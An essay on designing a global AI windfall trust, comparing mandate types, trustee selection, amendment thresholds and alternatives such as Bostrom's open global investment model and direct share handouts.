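Anyone can check a payout set by a formula. A $488 billion fund that pays out 4% owes each of eight billion people about $2.40, so a payment of $1.80 would show within a year that something was wrong. Trustees who wanted to cheat would have to tamper with the inputs, for example by undervaluing the assets, deducting inflated costs or padding the list of recipients. But the public's ability to spot a shortfall doesn't always prevent one. Every Alaskan can work out that the old dividend formula would have paid more than $3,000 this year, and the legislature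 set the dividend at $1,000 anyway.

Formulas become outdated as conditions change. Some founders of cash waqfs wrote the interest rate into the deed, and when market rates rose, the managers kept the difference. A formula also depends on a moral choice that someone has to make first. The equations in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) set a threshold for sharing the gains from automation, based on the cost of a universal basic income, but they do not determine who should get the money or whether cash is better than public services.

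A broad standard ages much better. The English statute of 1601 included the marriages of poor maids among its charitable purposes, which most people today would find quaint, but relieving poverty is still at the top of the modern list. However, almost any spending fits a broad standard. When the Eight Billion Fund's trustees let the poorest countries' share fall from 70% to 15%, they could say every year that medical research benefits all humanity. People still disagree about whether the Ford Foundation left its purpose, and the wording of that purpose doesn't settle the question.

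A mandate defined by a procedure hides drift even more completely, because whatever the council decides is what the mandate requires. An outsider can check only whether the members were entitled to their seats and followed the voting rules. Procedures also become outdated when the offices they rely on change or disappear. Boston abolished its selectmen 32 years after Franklin died, and Hawaii's supreme court became a very different body from the one Princess Bishop knew.

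Governments have long used administrative law to control agencies that know more than the legislators who created them and may stray from their original goals. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on this law to discuss handing governance to AI systems, but a fund's council also knows more than its founders and may stray from their goals. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, and a judge can strike down an arbitrary decision. If a fund's council had to give reasons too, its enforcers could challenge them in court.

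| Mandate | What an outsider can check | Where drift can hide | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Every payment | Valuations, costs and the list of recipients | Badly if money, work or people change |
| Standard | Very little | Almost anywhere | Well, if the trustees stay faithful |
| Procedure | Appointments, votes and published reasons | In the decisions themselves | Well, until the named offices change |

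A drafter can combine a formula with trustee discretion. A $488 billion fund spending 4% a year has about $19.5 billion to give away annually. If a formula reserved 60% of that for equal payments to people in the poorest countries, captured trustees could still misspend the other $7.8 billion, but taking any of the reserved $11.7 billion would leave a visible shortfall in the payments. If the formula became useless, the fund could still do some good with the discretionary money while the trustees tried to change the formula.

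### Ways to choose trustees

A self-perpetuating board, whose members choose their own successors, keeps politicians out, and its members have usually thought hard about the mandate. The Danish foundations whose companies last a long time typically have such boards. But the Ben & Jerry's directors also chose their own successors, and according to Fried and Reiter, they drifted until the company adopted the chair's cause as its own.

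A simple model shows how that can happen without any bad intentions. Nine trustees each have a score from 0 to 100 for commitment to the mandate. They serve nine-year terms, and one leaves each year. The other eight choose a replacement who scores on average two points lower than they do, a gap too small to notice in an interview. Those eight joined on average 4.5 years before the replacement, so scores fall by 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.44 points a year. That adds up to about 16 points in 35 years and 44 in a century.

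Now suppose that outsiders choose every other trustee and always find someone who scores 100. The board's average settles at 98. The insiders keep choosing people slightly less committed than themselves, but half of each generation starts at 100. The result depends on the outsiders never drifting, which would be hard to sustain over a century.

The Bishop Estate shows the risk of letting outsiders appoint trustees. For over a century the justices of one court chose its trustees, and once politicians controlled who joined that court, they controlled the trust. The American Legacy Foundation divided the power to appoint its board among attorneys general, governors and state legislators, and the board fought the tobacco companies in court for more than four years. This is only one case, and the attorneys general had just fought those companies themselves, which may also explain the board's resistance.

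American public pension funds provide a bigger sample. In a 2018 *Journal of Finance* paper, Aleksandar Andonov, Yael Hochberg and Joshua Rauh found that funds with more state officials on their boards earned less on private equity, and that the shortfall was larger where the finance industry gave more in political contributions. Boards dominated by members elected by workers and pensioners also did worse than average, though by less, apparently because those members had less financial experience. The study measured investment returns, so it can't show which kind of trustee is more loyal to a purpose.

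Electing the trustees of a fund for all of humanity would require a world election. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, held something close to one in 2000, when it let anyone over 16 with an email address and a postal address help elect five of its directors. About 34,000 people voted worldwide, but only about 130 of them chose the director for the African region. ICANN then gave up the elections. Under those terms, a company that wanted a friendly trustee from Africa would have needed to win over only about a hundred people.

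Lots are much harder to rig in advance because nobody knows who will be chosen. Venice chose its doge through many alternating rounds of lots and votes from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, so that no family could fix the result. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, recommended removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. But citizens' assemblies usually disband after giving advice, while trustees would control billions of dollars for years and might be bribed after the draw.

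Random selection can also produce lopsided boards. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, but a draw of nine trustees from the whole world would include no Africans about 15% of the time. Organisers can fix this by drawing separately from each region, but they can do less about people refusing to serve. Britain's climate assembly in 2020 invited 30,000 households and got fewer than 2,000 volunteers, and people willing to spend years running a trust fund would be even rarer.

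### How many votes to change the rules

Suppose each of nine trustees independently has a 20% chance of being captured at any given time. The chance that enough of them are captured to pass a bad amendment is then 2.0% if it needs five votes and 0.3% if it needs six. If a single appointer with the same 20% risk picked the whole board, the chance would be 20% whatever the voting rule.

Requiring six of nine trustees to approve an amendment also blocks some good ones. Suppose each trustee independently has a 60% chance of seeing that a reform is needed, for instance because the retraining rule has stopped making sense. A simple majority would pass the reform 73% of the time, but six or more trustees would support it only 48% of the time.

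Raising the threshold from five votes to six lowers the chance of passing a bad amendment by 1.7 percentage points and the chance of passing a useful reform by 25 points. The extra vote is therefore worth requiring only if a bad amendment does more than about 15 times as much damage as a missed reform. That seems plausible for an amendment that drops the word "impartially" but clearly not for one that changes the method of payment, so a mandate should set different thresholds for changes to its purpose and to its administrative rules.

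All this depends on the trustees being independent, and trustees on real boards rarely are. If three outside bodies each appoint three trustees who always vote together, capturing two of those bodies captures six of the nine trustees.

| How the nine trustees are linked | Five or more captured | Six or more captured | Five or more back a needed reform | Six or more back it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
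| Independent | 2.0% | 0.3% | 73% | 48% |
| Three appointers, three trustees each | 10.4% | 10.4% | 65% | 65% |
| One appointer | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

With three blocs, requiring six votes instead of five makes no difference, because a proposal never gets exactly five votes. To have any effect, the threshold would have to be seven, which needs all three appointers. That would cut the capture risk to 0.8% and the chance of reform to 22%.

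Shared politics does similar damage even when nine separate bodies appoint the trustees. Suppose that nationalism surges in the trustees' home countries one year in ten, raising each trustee's chance of capture to 65%, against 15% in other years. The average is still 20%, but the chance of a captured majority rises from 2.0% to 8.8%, and the chance of six or more captured trustees rises from 0.3% to 6.1%, about 20 times as high. Most of the danger comes in the bad years, so choosing trustees from countries with unrelated politics protects the trust better than raising the voting threshold.

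### Waiting periods and scheduled reviews

Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical wording, with a general election between the votes. A windfall trust could likewise require two votes on any amendment, with a change of board in between. If the two boards were independent, the chance of a captured majority on both would be about 0.04%, while a needed reform would pass both votes 54% of the time. Two simple-majority votes would therefore be less vulnerable to capture than a single vote requiring six trustees, and more likely to pass a needed reform.

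The drawback is delay, because with nine-year terms a complete turnover of trustees takes nine years. If a $488 billion fund had to spend half its budget on retraining, and the trustees saw in 2060 that the courses were useless, the fund would waste about $88 billion before the second vote.

If amendments took effect after a shorter delay, such as a year, a captured board would still be captured, but the enforcers would have had time to sue and newspapers time to notice. Under Delaware's procedure for rewriting a trust by consent, the parties could finish before anyone outside had heard of it. Waiting a year would do little harm for most changes. For emergencies, such as a host government about to seize the assets, the mandate could let trustees take a short list of measures immediately and give the enforcers power to reverse them.

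Scheduled reviews get trustees to consider reforms that nobody opposes but nobody gets round to. They also give a good reform more than one chance. If the trustees considered changing the retraining rule at two reviews ten years apart, with a fresh board each time, a six-vote threshold would pass the change 73% of the time, the same as a simple majority at a single review. A bad amendment would also get two chances, but would still pass only 0.6% of the time.

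Alaska's constitution requires the state to ask voters every ten years whether to hold a convention to revise it. In 2022, during the long dispute over the dividend, some supporters hoped a convention would guarantee the payments. About 70% of voters said no, many presumably worried about what else a convention might change. Scheduled reviews of a fund's mandate raise the same worry. If a company knew the mandate would be open for revision in 2055, it could spend the preceding years cultivating trustees, which it couldn't do for an amendment proposed without warning. It would have less to gain if the review could change only how the fund spends its money, not the fund's purpose.

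### Splitting the fund across countries

Dividing the money among trusts in several countries protects against a single hostile government, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. It makes the founder much less likely to lose everything but almost certain to lose a good deal. If ten trusts each ran an independent 2% yearly risk of straying from their purposes, on average between six and seven would have done so after 50 years, and the chance that all ten were still faithful would be about one in 24,000.

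Ten boards of nine would also need 90 good trustees, and if each trust spent $50 million a year on staff, auditors and lawyers, the total would be $500 million, about 2.6% of what a $488 billion fund could give away each year. Someone has to decide when a trust has gone bad and stop sending it money. If the other nine decide by vote, six captured trusts could cut off an honest one.

Countries also have different ideas of what a trust is. HCCH, the intergovernmental organisation that runs treaties on cross-border private law, has had to consider how its Trusts Convention applies to foundations, endowments and waqfs. Fewer than 20 countries have joined the convention. In a country without trusts, a judge might treat the trustee as the outright owner of the fund's assets.

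A fund could stay in one place and move if trouble came. In ADGM Courts' *NX (as Trustee of the EYZ Trust) v. AA (Beneficiary 1)* (2026), a judge in Abu Dhabi's international financial centre declared that a trust settled in 2010 had validly amended its terms to put its seat there, and that the centre's law now governed it. A similar power could help a faithful board protect the fund from a government about to seize it, but could also let a captured board escape an attorney general. Requiring the enforcers' consent to a move would address much of this risk, provided they could give it within days.

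### The Windfall Trust project

Duettmann and King (2022), in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, report that the Windfall Trust team had five legal forms to study: a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Gibraltar company limited by guarantee, a waqf and a Singapore company limited by guarantee. The team valued the Swiss association because it was easy to prototype. It expected a first version to cost about $100,000, if lawyers worked for free, and to take a year to set up. It expected anything more sophisticated to take over five years.

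These legal forms give control to different people. The members of a Swiss association have the final say, and members of a company limited by guarantee can usually rewrite its constitution with a three-quarters vote. If the members of either were a few dozen founders, they would in effect be a self-perpetuating board, and if they were all eight billion people, they could not meet. A Guernsey trust can last forever, but it needs an enforcer if its purpose is non-charitable. A traditional waqf is the hardest of these forms to amend.

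The project's plan for the money is closer to a formula. The Future of Life Institute imagined a fund in which "everyone born on earth" would be entitled to a share, and its research covered "payout algorithms" as well as governance and investment. Yelizarova describes a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals that would begin with the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew. Starting with the poorest is sensible while the fund is too small to pay everyone. But a captured board would want to control the order of expansion, so the mandate would need to fix it, for example by using an outside body's measure of average income.

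Yelizarova suggests funding this with shares in AI companies, taxes, and a levy that large firms replacing many of their workers would have to pay to keep their access to advanced AI. She notes that the levy would require AI labs to coordinate and firms to comply.

She also contrasts Alaska with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who pay members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year out of casino revenue. Alaska can cut its payment, whereas tribal law protects the Cherokee dividend. Children's shares are held in trust until they grow up, and they often have to take a course in managing money before they receive them. But a legal entitlement to $2.40 from strangers would be harder to defend than one within a tribe, which is a small community that knows who its members are and elects its own government.

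The project has since turned to policy work, and nobody has tried out any of these designs with real money.

### When a company would keep its promise

Whatever its mandate, the trust depends on the company continuing to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to study when a company would want to. It starts from an earlier model of a race to build very powerful AI, in which each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. That level is the firm's chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out the prize for everyone. Safety slows a firm down, and the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins.

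Firms also differ in how much they mind losing, which is termed "enmity" in the model. An enmity of 0.5 means that a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When all the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead over the next firm divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is only 0.4.

Bova and colleagues then added a clause under which the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. They measured the firms' dislike of the chosen causes, *d*, on the same scale as enmity. Enmity is multiplied by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*), which reduces it because a loser gets some satisfaction from the donations. If the winner pledges half the prize and *d* is 0.2, the factor is 0.5/0.9, enmity falls to about 0.28, and the winner's safety rises to 72%.

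| | Winner's safety | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half the prize pledged, mild dislike of the causes (0.2) | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Half the prize pledged, strong dislike of the causes (0.8) | 48% | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Every firm in the middle row is better off, because the prize would probably be lost without the clause and probably survives with it, which outweighs the smaller share. Every firm in the bottom row is worse off and would refuse to sign. If a winner would be 40% safe without a clause, no clause is worth having once *d* exceeds about 0.71.

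Bova and colleagues conclude that firms have more to gain from the clause as the race becomes more dangerous, and that few would want to leave it once they learned where they stood. This is encouraging about whether firms would sign, but less so about whether they would keep paying for decades. The model ends when somebody wins, so it doesn't cover a safe and very rich firm's later decisions about whether to make the next payment. They also found that a firm with a lead large enough to be fully safe without the clause gains nothing from it, and that firm is the one most likely to owe a windfall. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor joins.

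The relevant quantity for a mandate is *d*, because a company would dislike a fund less if it had a say in the causes. Giving it that say would make it more willing to join, but would also make the fund easier to capture. One way to avoid this is to settle the causes before anyone signs. The company can then decide whether it can accept them, and it needs no influence afterwards.

### Shares instead of a trust

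Bostrom, who coined the phrase "windfall clause", has since proposed an alternative without a special fund. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies should develop human-level AI and let people and governments all over the world buy their shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies. Different classes of share could give profits and votes to different groups, and founders might hold shares that each carry 1,000 votes.

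His case rests on property law, which is old and widely understood, and on self-interest. If politicians and rich families in many countries owned the companies, they would resist any government that tried to seize them. Officials' family money protected the waqfs in much the same way. Bostrom would add technical obstacles. A group of countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of the countries kept sending signed messages. The threshold could be set so that no country could shut them down alone, but two-thirds of the countries together could.

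Bostrom compares the fairness of his model with that of an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of people would have nothing. For world share ownership, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but argues that they would probably have even less under most realistic alternatives.

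That reply works against a nationalised project, but not against a windfall trust. The World Inequality Lab estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. If a $488 billion windfall were distributed in proportion to wealth, people in that half would get a one-time payment averaging about $2.40. An equal split would give each of them $61. Bostrom would be happy for sovereign funds and charities to hold shares on behalf of people too poor to buy them, and some vehicle under the United Nations might also do so. Those bodies would need their own trustees and mandates.

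Wide ownership also gives more people a reason to protect the companies from regulation. Zuckerman worries that an American government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate AI firms strictly. If 40 governments held such shares, each would have the same reason to regulate them lightly.

Bostrom considers the possibility that AI could create so much wealth that one slightly generous shareholder could make everyone on Earth rich. He doesn't rely on it, partly because nobody knows how donors would behave after such a change. Anyone who does expect this outcome has little need for a windfall trust. The trust matters most if the windfall is large but still small enough for people to fight over.

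### Paying people directly

If trustees are the weak point, one alternative is to give people the money or the shares directly, without them. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give American adults a stake in technology stocks. A global version could give every living person an equal number of the company's shares and then close.

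Yelizarova cites Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union. Most people had never owned shares and badly needed cash, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became the oligarchs. She thinks Czechoslovakia did better because its economy was steadier and its government explained the scheme to the public. Most Czechs, however, put their vouchers into private investment funds. Some of the fund managers were worse trustees than the government they replaced, and stripped the assets so thoroughly that the Czech word for it, "tunnelling", entered economics textbooks.

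A single handout also misses everyone born later. At about 130 million births a year, more than four billion people would be born between 2035 and 2070 without a share, and they are the generation that may never earn wages. A permanent fund can include them, but someone has to manage it.

A fund that only made equal payments would leave its trustees far fewer decisions, since they would not choose grants, causes or countries, but they would still have to know who exists. Worldcoin, a company that Duettmann and King's workshop heard from, planned to identify people by scanning their eyes, so that nobody could collect a basic income twice. If 5% of the names on a list of eight billion were false, almost $1 billion a year would go to whoever had invented them. Whoever kept the list could also leave out a region its government disliked.

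The trustees would also keep investing the capital, and the retired executives would benefit most from controlling those investments. Suppose they had captured the Equal Share Trust, and it overpaid their old company by $100 billion for data centres. The fund would shrink from $488 billion to $388 billion, and each person's annual payment would fall from about $2.44 to $1.94, but the payments would still be equal and follow the formula exactly.
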